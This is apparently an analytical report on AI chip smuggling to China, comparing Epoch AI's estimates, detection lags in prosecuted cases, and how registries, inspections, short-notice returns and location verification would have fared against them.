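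The 82% figure also has a weakness. Epoch AI supports it partly by pointing out that all known diversion cases went through middlemen, but a company that secretly buys through its own foreign subsidiary is the kind of smuggler that would not become a known case.

### What happens when the two are averaged

The two calculations give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI combines them by averaging their random draws in each round of the simulation, with more weight on diversion. For example, if the diversion model produced 300,000 in one round and the resale model produced 1.1 million, the combined result would be around 650,000.

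Averaging narrows the interval because a very high draw from one model rarely coincides with a very high draw from the other. The separate intervals span factors of about nine and ten, while the combined interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a factor of 5.5. Averaging also raises the median, as Epoch AI acknowledges. This happens because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, which raises the median of the averaged draws more than the median of either distribution.

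This would be reasonable if the two models measured the same quantity with unrelated errors, but they are not fully independent because they share press reports and assumptions about which chips smugglers prefer. If we instead assume that one model is right and the other wrong, with even odds for each, the 90% interval is roughly 200,000 to 2 million H100e.

The averaging distorts the low end of the estimate most. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, but the diversion calculation alone gives about a one-in-five chance that it is lower.

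Another way to combine two lists is *capture-recapture*, which ecologists use to count fish. They mark a first catch, release it, and see how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. If the catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish, and m fish appear in both, the population is about

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Epoch AI's tables appear suited to this only at first. They list 12 diversion cases and six resale cases with a stated number of chips, and five cases appear in both tables. The formula gives 12 × 6 / 5, or about 14 schemes in all, which would mean that investigators and reporters had found nearly all of them.

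That estimate is worthless because the method needs two independent samples. Epoch AI entered the five shared cases (a college student, a merchant in Shenzhen and three brokers) in both tables because, for each case, a single news report described both how the chips left the legal trade and how someone sold them in China. Shared sources make the overlap too large, which makes the population estimate too low.

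In other cases, the overlap is unknown. Many of the servers in the Financial Times investigation came from Super Micro, and Epoch AI says it can't tell whether some are the same ones that Liaw and the others allegedly diverted. Someone with the serial numbers from both sources could match the servers, which might make the formula usable.

### Evidence since April 2026

Later evidence comes from trade records rather than dealers or indictments. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000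 chips.

The pattern fits smuggling, because a smuggler has to mislead officials in Malaysia but has less to fear from customs officers in China. But trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, China may attribute a server to the country that built it even if it arrived through Hong Kong, while Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. Still, if most of the gap is smuggling, this route accounts for about a fifth of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

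A much larger claim concerns Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a report by The Information that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia shipments, based on two people who know her. Chinese companies reportedly used these shipments to move about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how many of those chips Megaspeed had bought.

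If the 240,000 chips are real and separate from the cases on Epoch AI's list, the list grows from 157,000 chips to almost 400,000. The 25% was already an allowance for schemes like this one that had not yet come to light, so it shouldn't be applied again to the new figure to get a total of 1.6 million. Either most of the smuggling has now been exposed, or the total is far higher than 466,000, and the report alone isn't enough to tell which.

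ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 smuggled H100-equivalents (H100e). After prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, ChinaTalk raised its lower bound, and the median rose to 312,000. A single indictment increased the estimate by 30%, which suggests the earlier figure was only loosely constrained by evidence.

### Counting only what is in the documents

C4ADS, the nonprofit that traced Megaspeed's ownership, searches government and trade records for restricted chips and adds up the ones it finds, without using a model. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) covers Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, in which universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. One state institute bought four A100s for a "refined communications management platform" from a supplier that was not an authorized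 Nvidia distributor. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

At the universities' average price of $30,000 a chip, the shipments contained about 440 chips. Adding the 56 brings the total to around 500, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate.

The contrast reflects what the documents record more than how many chips were smuggled. C4ADS counts a chip only if a record names it, and the Hao Global network allegedly shipped its chips as "adapters". Private companies, which are likely to be the largest buyers, don't publish tenders for their servers. C4ADS writes that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

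Such counts may include chips that entered China legally, so they are not a firm minimum for smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the successive bans. A university's contract for four A100s in 2025 shows that someone in China had the chips to sell, but they may be old chips that were imported lawfully.

Procurement records are better evidence of who wants the chips than of how many have been smuggled. In 2024 C4ADS identified 12 state-affiliated buyers in more than 100,000 documents. Costello (2026), at the data company WireScreen, analyzed over 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies linked to them, including shell companies. Nobody has found a sound way to estimate the total number of chips from such a list of buyers.

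### Nvidia's changing position

While outsiders were building these models, Nvidia said "there is no evidence of chip diversion" in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, made the same claim in 2025, after Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers that likely contained Nvidia chips.

By October 2026, Nvidia had gone from denying the evidence of smuggling to playing down the amount. It called smuggling "a drop in the bucket," according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

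Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having misled the public with his earlier statements. Mollman reports that Huang denied lying, saying he had believed that Megaspeed diverted nothing. Huang also said that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspections in which "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes." That is hard to reconcile with his remark a month earlier, quoted by Grunewald, that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia may have checked the boxes on a later visit, but it has not published the count.

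Huang's acknowledgment means Nvidia accepts that smuggling happens, but he did not say how many chips have been smuggled. Nvidia has the best data for estimating the number. It could compare serial numbers from Chinese listings, seized goods and customers' racks with its sales records, and publish how many do not match.

### Three percent of the world, a third of China

"A drop in the bucket" may even be fair if the bucket is Nvidia's worldwide sales. ChinaTalk cites a world total of about 20 million H100e, of which Epoch AI's 660,000 would be

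660,000 / 20,000,000 = 3.3%

with a range of 1.5% to 8% across the 90% interval. Suppose that a registry had listed every AI chip at the end of 2025 under its declared buyer and that all its other entries were true. Smuggling to China would still have held tracking completeness, measured in computing capacity, to about 97%, or somewhere between 92% and 98.5%. The public discovery of a scheme does little to improve this, since investigators usually learn that the chips left their recorded place without learning where they are now.

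Inside China the same chips weigh far more. ChinaTalk estimates that the country had about 460,000 H100e of legally imported chips and 904,000 of domestic ones. With Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling added, the smuggled share is

660,000 / (460,000 + 904,000 + 660,000) ≈ 33%

and the range is 18% to 54%. An inspector who reconstructed China's stock from lawful imports and domestic production would miss about a third of the computing capacity, and at the upper end more than half.

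The denominator leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates these at about 1 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Counting them as Chinese capacity lowers the smuggled share to 22%. These figures are consistent with Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's computing capacity. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 was much lower, with smuggled chips making up 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, partly because Nvidia was still legally selling China large numbers of H20s.

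A second ChinaTalk article estimated China's total from what its AI models need and also reached 2.8 million H100e, including rented chips. That supports the total but is little help in estimating how much of it was smuggled. The uncertainty about rented chips alone spans 1.2 million H100e, so the smuggled part could be twice as large or close to zero and the total would be the same.

All three estimates cover only chips smuggled into China. Grunewald and Fist mention a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Allen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* (WireScreen, November 2026) identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia, at least one of which says it gets them from Malaysia. Chips smuggled to countries other than China would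 make worldwide tracking even less complete. Nearly all the evidence is also about Nvidia, which has an estimated 80% to 95% of the market, so smuggling of other makers' chips could have gone unnoticed.

The estimates also end with 2025. Epoch AI was unsure whether smuggling would rise or fall in 2026, since Washington had loosened its controls on paper and prosecutors had broken up several large schemes. The legal supply has been small: Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licenses by November. Smuggling has evidently continued. In October, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of AI servers that someone had declared as electric components and planned to send on to another Asian country, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If smugglers had kept up their estimated 2025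 pace, they would have brought another 440,000 H100e into China by the end of November.

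## How quickly is diversion detected, and by whom?

Malaysian officials caught a shipment of mislabeled servers in October 2026 before it left the country, but in most known cases, chips had allegedly been in China for months or years before prosecutors charged anyone. The median delay from the first alleged diversion to an arrest, charge or guilty plea is about 20 months. The true delay is almost certainly longer, because the median excludes the slowest cases, which have yet to be discovered.

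### The dates in eight cases

The table shows when a seller or an official is first known to have suspected diversion, when officials first acted, when charges were brought and when the public found out. A dash means there is no firm date.

| Case | First alleged diversion | First known suspicion | First known official action | Arrest, charge or plea | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | — | — | August 2025 | August 2025 |
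| Singapore (Li, Wei and Woon) | 2023 | — | — | Early 2025 | Early 2025 |
| Lui and EarthMade | 2023 | — | — | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Super Micro | October 2023 | By August 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Janford Realtor | October 2024 | — | Between January and November 2025 | November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Hao Global | November 2024 | February 2025 | February 2025 | October 2025 | December 2025 |
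| Keelung, Taiwan | After March 2025 | — | — | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Megaspeed | None established | 2024 | 2024 | None | Late 2025 |

The Hao Global dates are the firmest, because Hsu pleaded guilty. He bought his first 60 baseboards in October 2024, and a courier collected them the next month and flew them to Hong Kong via Singapore, according to The Wire China. *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Chinese national living in Southern California also pleaded guilty to conspiracy on January 16, 2026, in what appears to be the ALX case.

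The other starting dates are allegations. For Lui and the Singapore defendants, only the year is known, so the calculations below start in mid-2023. The Keelung case has no public starting date, but Nvidia didn't announce the B300 until March 2025, so nobody could have diverted B300s more than 17 months before the charges.

In the Super Micro case, the indictment came about 29 months after the alleged scheme began, or at most 26 months after the first purchase. AsiaOne's report on the indictment dates the scheme from around October 2023, but the U.S. Department of Justice places Company-1's purchases in 2024 and 2025. The alleged conspirators may have spent a few months planning before any server moved. Prosecutors filed the indictment on March 17, 2026, and unsealed it two days later, according to Nonpro Archive.

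| Stage, counted from the first alleged diversion | Cases | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known suspicion | 3 | 3 to 13 months | 3 to 22 months |
| First known official action | 3 | 3 to 13 months | 3 to 26 months |
| Arrest, charge or plea | 7 | About 20 months | 11 to about 38 months |
| Public | 7 | About 20 months | 13 to about 39 months |

The upper two medians are imprecise because Janford is the middle case in both, and the dates on which law enforcement stopped its later shipments are not public. The medians exclude Megaspeed because nobody has established that it diverted chips.

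The lower two medians also depend on the starting date. Fox alleges that the Hong Kong logistics company behind some of Hsu's purchases had been conspiring to export Nvidia hardware since November 2023, a year before Hsu's first shipment. Parameter, a news site, reports that prosecutors say the Janford network began in September 2023, also about a year before its first known shipment. With these earlier dates, the median time to a charge rises from 20 months to 26.

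The Super Micro charges came ten months after the alleged $510 million in spring shipments. When he announced the charges, US Attorney Jay Clayton praised the investigators' "swift action" (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), which is accurate if one counts from the Commerce Department's visit three months earlier.

### Who noticed first?

Sellers were quickest to suspect diversion when they examined the customer closely. English's group allegedly placed its first order in October 2023, and people at the sellers and the chip maker raised doubts before any chips moved.

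Law enforcement took much longer. According to Gerut, authorities arrested Zheng on March 22, 2026, and English and Kelly surrendered three days later, 29 months after the first order. In the meantime, the group allegedly tried again in April 2024. When one seller refuses an order, other sellers remain exposed unless someone warns them.

Super Micro's compliance staff also had doubts and held up shipments, but the dates are not public. The earliest check with a public date is the August 2025 audit, 22 months after the diversion allegedly began. The staff may well have been suspicious a year before the audit.

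In the Hao Global case, BIS was the first to detect the diversion. Its agents detained 32 baseboards in Atlanta in February 2025, three months after Hsu's first shipment, though it is unclear why they picked that shipment. According to Fox, the Houston company still scheduled another pickup of chips on March 14, apparently from the same seller. Either BIS was letting the network run to trace it, or nobody had warned the seller about its customer.

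BIS needed a tip to find the warehouse where the relabeling took place. Agents received information about the pallets on May 10, 2025, and that same day interviewed a representative of the logistics company that leased the building. An undercover agent was inside on May 12, and agents had removed the chips by May 13. Erich Grunewald told The Wire China that somebody had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart."

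The tip exposed goods from more than one group. An invoice on one pallet listed an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s and Australia as the destination. In a document about how to answer BIS, the alleged smugglers wrote that they could not explain 100 H200 cards in the same warehouse because the cards belonged to someone else. Some of the other pallets came from a Massachusetts retailer, not from Hsu. Without the tip, these chips might have left without anyone looking for them.

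BIS was quickest when it had an informant. An employee of Yuan's company in Virginia, who had agreed to help after agents made contact, reported on May 28, 2025, that Nvidia chips were in the company's office. There were 85 A100s, worth about $663,000. A truck collected them on June 2, and the next day agents found them in a New Jersey warehouse that normally handles only imports. The chips were labeled "contactor controllers" and had a packing slip for Germany.

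After the agents' visit, the paperwork listed the chips under a new description, "PCIE Modules," and a new destination, Taiwan. BIS then detained them on June 6, nine days after the informant's message. Without an informant, agents would have had to pick out 26 boxes described as contactor controllers from everything else that passes through Newark.

Quick detection also gives smugglers less time to prepare their documents. When BIS detained the goods in New Jersey, the alleged owners had no consistent set of contracts and invoices. They spent early June discussing which company to present as the buyer, and whether to build a website for one they called a shell. Yuan allegedly pointed out that some of the documents would have the wrong dates. Company-1 had much longer to prepare, and its leases and replicas were allegedly good enough to get it through an audit.

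The Commerce Department was suspicious of Megaspeed before the company made most of its purchases. If detection is dated from the first suspicion, this case counts as an early success, even though the chips kept arriving.

Journalists do not appear to have been the first to detect the diversion in any of the American prosecutions. But Bloomberg was the first to report the gap in Megaspeed's stock, and it later found the GB300s in China. Super Micro claims some of the credit for the arrests of its two former employees in Taiwan.

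### Did any routine record raise the alarm?

No customs filing, license file or inventory list is publicly known to have exposed one of these schemes without a person first pointing to it. The closest example is probably Super Micro's order book, since the growth in Company-1's purchases seems to have prompted the holds.

The New York shipping company that declared the relabeled chips as "adapters" left the classification number blank in every export filing, starting on March 12, 2025. Exporters declare this number for controlled goods, and it determines whether they need a license. Fox calls a blank field an indication of possible diversion, but nobody acted on it. The earliest database query his complaint describes was in May, the same month as the tip and two months after the first filing.

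BIS could presumably search for blank fields automatically. The search would also return many harmless shipments, because most goods declared as adapters are adapters. It would work better combined with other warning signs, such as an exporter whose address is a co-working space.

In the ALX case, export and business records were useful mainly after the shipments had taken place. Investigators used them to reconstruct the shipments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025), but the exports allegedly went on for 33 months.

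Company checks can also miss small orders when only larger ones require a visit to the client. In the Keelung case, eight servers allegedly went to China through the defendants' company in Japan, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Eight is the largest order that would not have required a visit, though that may be a coincidence.

### How many chips did anyone stop?

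Investigators who trace a server two years after it is diverted can prosecute the people who sent it, but they can't seize it from a data center in China.

The New Jersey detention included about 1,460 chips, assuming eight per baseboard or server. Together with the 256 chips stopped in Atlanta and the 85 from Virginia, BIS kept about 1,800 chips from this network. The next table compares such interceptions with the chips that allegedly got through, also assuming eight chips in each of the other servers.

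| Case | Chips stopped | Chips that allegedly reached China |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global and its network | 1,800 | 1,776 |
| Janford Realtor | 130 | 400 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 450 | 590 |
| Lui and EarthMade | None reported | More than 8,000 |
| Super Micro, spring 2025 only | None reported | 14,500 |
| Total | 2,380 | 25,300 |

About 9% of these chips never reached China. That figure overstates the authorities' success, because it includes only about three weeks of the Super Micro shipments. Officials stopped almost half of the chips in the three smaller cases but reportedly none in the two large ones. Early interceptions may have kept the smaller schemes small.

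Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips had been smuggled by the end of 2025. BIS and other American agencies are known to have stopped about 1,900 by then, or 0.4% of that number. There were probably unannounced seizures too, but they would have to be very large to raise that share substantially.

Refused sales may have stopped more chips than officials did. The 600 restricted servers in English's first order would have held 4,800 chips at eight to a server, twice as many as officials stopped in all the cases in the table. The group might not have been able to pay for them, and a determined buyer might have found the same chips elsewhere. But a seller can refuse a doubtful order while it still knows exactly where every chip is.

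### Why are the observed lags too short?

The table includes only schemes that somebody has found. A scheme that began in January 2026 can appear in it today only if it was found in under 11 months. If it takes three years to find, it will be missing until 2029.

A simple example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that ten schemes start on January 1 of every year from 2023 to 2026. Out of each ten, the authorities find two after one year, two after two years, two after three and two after four. They never find the other two. At the end of 2026, the known cases look like this:

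| Year the schemes started | Found after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | Not found yet | Average lag of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 years |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | 2 | — | 4 | 2.0 years |
| 2025 | 2 | 2 | — | — | 6 | 1.5 years |
| 2026 | 2 | — | — | — | 8 | 1.0 year |

The 20 known schemes have a median lag of two years, but the median for all 40, including those that nobody will ever find, is three years. The last column also falls steadily from 2.5 years to one, which makes the authorities appear to be getting faster, although their performance never changes in this example.

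The real cases follow the same pattern. The four schemes that allegedly began in 2022 or 2023 took between about 20 and 38 months to reach a charge, and the three that began later took 17 months or less. We would expect this difference even if BIS had learned nothing since 2022. The short lags in the Hao Global and Janford cases may not be typical of schemes from late 2024, because any slower ones from that time may still be running.

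### Has detection become faster in 2026?

Grouping the cases by the year of the charge instead reverses the trend. The median lag is about 17 months for the four cases charged in 2025 and 29 months for the three charged in 2026. This comparison is also biased, because the export controls date from October 2022 and a lag as long as Lui's was hardly possible before 2026. The longest possible lag grows every month, and the average will tend to grow with it.

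A fairer measure would be the share of schemes that the authorities catch within, say, a year of the first diversion, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many schemes began, and that number is unknown.

Authorities are bringing more cases, but the evidence doesn't show that they are finding new schemes sooner. There are some encouraging signs from 2026. Fifty-six of the 130 servers in the Keelung case never left Taiwan, and Malaysia stopped its shipment in transit. At least three governments in Asia are now investigating, whereas three years earlier most enforcement depended on American agents. But authorities took until this fall to charge Lui over sales from 2023 and 2024, and reporters, rather than authorities, found the GB300s in China.

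### Would a larger budget shorten the lag?

BIS is small for its task. Its budget was about $191 million in 2025, when a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia. It carries out somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year worldwide, for every kind of controlled product. The same staff also police chip-making machines and design software. By Gerut's figures, two such cases, against Applied Materials and Cadence, account for about $347 million of the nearly $420 million in semiconductor penalties and forfeitures that BIS announced in the year to May 2026.

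Congress has since added $44 million to the budget, with provisions for new officers in Taiwan and Finland. For fiscal 2027 the administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, which Gerut writes would double the export control workforce. But The Wire China describes a steady exodus of BIS staff since the start of 2025 and cites a report that the administration forced out two officials who worked on China's access to technology.

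The 13 months between Hsu's first shipment and the public announcement show where more staff could help:

- three months until BIS detained the goods in Atlanta
- three more until the tip about the New Jersey warehouse
- five until the guilty plea
- two until the court documents became public

The best opportunity to detect the diversion was in the second period. BIS already knew Hsu's name, and an agent assigned to him might have followed the March pickup to the warehouse. An analyst with time to review export filings might have noticed the adapters. The Super Micro case offered a similar opportunity, because the only reported Commerce visit to Company-1 came after it had bought most or all of its $2.5 billion in servers.

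More money would help less where nobody has reason to be suspicious. Agents got inside two days after hearing about the New Jersey pallets, so a bigger staff could hardly have responded faster. More visits of the same kind to Company-1 might also have meant more inspections of dummies. Rewarding informants could cost less than adding staff or visits. Grunewald points to a bipartisan bill that would encourage whistleblowers and suggests BIS could pay them a percentage of the penalty.

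Finding schemes sooner also matters less for tracking than finding more of them. At Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025, smugglers move about 23,000 chips a month. If the authorities eventually discover a quarter of those, cutting six months from the lag would reduce the number of undetected chips at any moment by

23,000 × 0.25 × 6 ≈ 35,000

The other three-quarters add about 210,000 chips a year to those that nobody ever finds, however fast the successful investigations go.

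The claim that more money shortens the lag is also hard to test with the cases so far. Most investigations take years, so the charges brought in 2025 and 2026 largely reflect the staff BIS had earlier, and people it hires in 2027 may not show results until 2029. If the larger budget works, the published lags could get longer for a while, because new investigators would also uncover old schemes like Lui's.

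## Which of these cases would a registry, inspections or location checks have caught?

Tips, informants and employees who became suspicious exposed many of the known schemes. Researchers have proposed routine checks that would not depend on anyone speaking up: a registry of owners, inspections of randomly chosen chips, short-notice orders to hand chips in, and location checks, which use the delay in a chip's signed reply to limit how far away it can be. Inspections, hand-in orders or location checks, done properly, would each probably have caught nearly all of the large schemes. A registry alone would have caught few of them, because the companies reporting to it were often part of the scheme.

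### How each check works

In a registry, the chipmaker records each chip's serial number and first buyer. For every later sale, the seller reports the buyer and the site where the chips are going, and the buyer confirms that they arrived. Nobody checks the chips themselves, so the accuracy of the entries depends on both companies reporting honestly. The registry is more useful as a list for inspectors to work from. Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS run it and would ideally include re-exports from third countries, though they doubt that every government would cooperate.

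In a random inspection, an independent inspector picks serial numbers at random, travels to the recorded site and asks to see those chips. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. Inspectors would also check the credentials of the people showing them around, since one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. The strongest test is attestation, a signed proof of a chip's identity that a replica cannot produce.

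A short-notice return lets BIS check chips without sending an inspector. BIS names a few serial numbers, and the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff verify them and send them back. The disruption should be small because data centers already replace broken chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. An owner might get one chip back from Shenzhen within two days, but returning 50 chips from different servers would be much harder.

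In location verification, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an attestation request over the network and records how long the signed reply takes to arrive. The checker then converts that time into a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

The conversion relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so

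maximum distance = 150 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, or 25 over ordinary optical fiber.

A slow reply proves much less, because congestion, a roundabout route or slow signing can all add time. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area further. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the same principle to estimate the true locations of VPN servers, which relay internet traffic. VPN operators sometimes misstate those locations.

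### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Suppose that a fraction f of the listed chips are missing from their recorded sites. A randomly chosen chip is then present with probability 1 − f, and n randomly chosen chips are all present with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 3% of chips are missing, roughly the smuggled share of the world's AI computing capacity by Epoch AI's estimate, 100 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 37% are missing, the unexplained share of Megaspeed's imports, 10 checks have about a 99% chance. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as the checks cover only a small part of them.

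| Share of chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 37% | 7 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One missing chip shows that there is a gap but not how big it is. The number of checks needed to find one depends on how inspectors choose chips. If 10 million chips exist, Janford's 400 are 0.004% of them, and inspectors sampling from the whole world would need about 75,000 checks for a 95% chance of picking one. If they had sampled a few chips from every buyer instead, a single visit to Janford would have been enough. A registry makes this possible because it lists the chips each company is supposed to have.

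BIS's existing checks are much sparser. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 174 post-shipment verifications in fiscal 2024, against 1,786,369 exports of all kinds to China and Hong Kong, or about one verification per 10,000 exports. At that rate, random checks would have had a 0.2% chance of selecting any of ALX's 21 shipments to Singapore and Malaysia. BIS selects shipments it considers risky, so its real odds should be better. But of the 642 verifications it selected for China and Hong Kong over five years, 23 never took place, and BIS's managers learned this only from the audit.

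### When random checks find nothing

The formula assumes that inspectors can recognize a missing chip, that they choose the sample themselves and that the list is complete. If any of these assumptions is false, the result can be badly wrong.

| What goes wrong | 100 checks, 3% missing | 10 checks, 37% missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 99% |
| Inspectors recognize only one false entry in five | 45% | 54% |
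| Inspectors accept labels, and every missing chip has a labeled replica | 0% | 0% |
| The operator chooses the sample | 0% | 0% |
| The missing chips were never listed | 0% | 0% |

The second row replaces f with f × d, where d is the chance that inspectors recognize a false entry. This is probably too optimistic because it assumes that each check is independent. Inspectors who accept one dummy server will most likely accept others like it.

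An operator who chooses which chips are checked can hide a very large number of missing ones. A company with 86,000 real chips and 50,000 missing ones could pass 86,000 checks in a row by showing only the real ones. Announcing the chosen serial numbers weeks ahead is nearly as bad, because it gives the operator time to prepare for those particular chips.

Even honest and competent inspectors can miss chips that nobody listed. The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting facilities, and Avellar and Grunewald write that this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Chip inspectors could partly compensate by also picking chips they see in racks and looking up their numbers in the registry, but this would find unlisted chips only in buildings they can enter.

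### The checks against the known cases

Most of the allegations remain unproven, but the next table treats them as true to test the checks. It also assumes that the registry lists every chip, that independent inspectors choose a sample that includes chips from every buyer, and that every chip can sign replies.

| Case | Registry alone | Random inspection | Short-notice return | Location check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
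| Janford Realtor | No: the front company would confirm delivery | Yes: it had no data center | Yes: the chips were in China | Yes: no reply from Florida |
| Hao Global | Perhaps: the Thai company might deny the order | Yes: no chips at the Thai site | Yes: the chips were in China | Yes: no reply from Thailand |
| ALX Solutions | Perhaps: freight forwarders would appear as holders | Yes: no customer at the stated address | Yes: nobody there to return them | Yes: no reply from Singapore |
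| Li, Wei and Woon | No: Li controlled the declared end user | Yes, if the servers had moved on | Yes, if the servers had moved on | Yes, if the servers had moved on |
| Keelung | No: the defendants had set up a buyer | Yes, for the 74 servers in China | Yes, for the same 74 | Yes, for the same 74 |
| Lui and EarthMade | Perhaps: a real end user might deny the order | Yes, once the servers left Malaysia | Yes, once they left | Yes, once they left |
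| Super Micro | No: Company-1's executives took part | Only if inspectors tested the machines | Yes: a replica cannot sign | Yes, unless "in storage" excused the silence |
| Megaspeed | No, but it would list the chips to look for | Yes, if inspectors also searched the warehouses | Yes: the owner could return stored chips | Partly: stored chips are silent too |
| Six chips in a suitcase | No: the seller could fail to report the sale | Almost never: too few chips | Almost never: too few chips | Yes: it covers every chip |

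A registry does poorly in the table because so many of the cases involved false end users, and a company that lies to the seller will also lie to the registry. Inspections and location checks do better because they require the chip itself, which a smuggler no longer has. If three-quarters of Company-1's servers had gone to China, for example, a demand for three randomly chosen chips would have had a 98% chance of including at least one that the company could not hand over.

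Short-notice returns are probably most effective in the large cases, since they work even for chips in boxes. In the Megaspeed dispute, Nvidia and its critics disagree about whether tens of thousands of chips are in warehouses or in China. Megaspeed could settle much of it by producing 50 chips that BIS had picked. Location checks are most effective for small lots, because they test every chip rather than a sample.

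This comparison overstates how well the checks would work, though. The smugglers planned around the controls that existed at the time, and some made little effort to do even that. Janford, for example, didn't have a plausible building. Under stricter checks, some smugglers would have given up and others would have worked harder to deceive the checkers. The table also covers only discovered schemes.

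None of the checks would have revealed Alibaba's reported use of Megaspeed's chips.

The checks would also have come too late to stop the first deliveries. If every chip had to pass a location check within 90 days of delivery, Company-1's first servers would have failed in spring 2024, when they may already have been in China. Super Micro could then have refused the company's later orders. If Company-1's purchases were spread evenly over 2024 and 2025, those orders made up seven-eighths of the total, or about $2.2 billion worth.

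### Finding that a chip is missing is not finding the chip

A failed check gives investigators the chip's serial number, the last company responsible for it and a date by which it had gone missing. In the Super Micro case, that information would have led them to Company-1 but not to any data center in China.

Location verification has the same limit. A reply can confirm that a chip is near Kuala Lumpur. But if the chip is in Shenzhen, its new owner has no reason to connect it to a landmark server, so the checker usually gets no reply. The chip could also be in a crate or broken, so a missing reply doesn't establish that it is in China.

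Bloomberg found GB300s in a Chinese data center, but the public record does not show who last held them legally. With a registry, someone who read a serial number off one of those chips could look up its last recorded owner, even if that owner had passed every earlier check.

US authorities have placed hidden tracking devices in server shipments that they consider likely to be diverted, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which cites Reuters. These devices can work during transport, when a chip cannot respond to a location check. But officials have to suspect a shipment in advance to put a tracker in it.

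### What the technology can do today

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary location check has worked on H100s. Nvidia announced monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and has since made it generally available for free. A data center operator installs a small program on its servers that sends information about the chips to Nvidia's cloud. The software can indicate which country a chip is in, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*.

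Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software would have been of limited use in the known cases, because its attestation works only for the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. The software can monitor H100s and H200s but can't attest them, and Nvidia does not list the A100 as supported. Among the cases in the table, only the Keelung servers are known to have contained only chips that the software can fully verify. The H100 prototype suggests that older chips could do more than Nvidia's product currently offers.

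The larger problem is that installation is generally voluntary, and Company-1 is very unlikely to have opted in. A missing report is a warning sign only if every buyer is required to keep its chips reporting.

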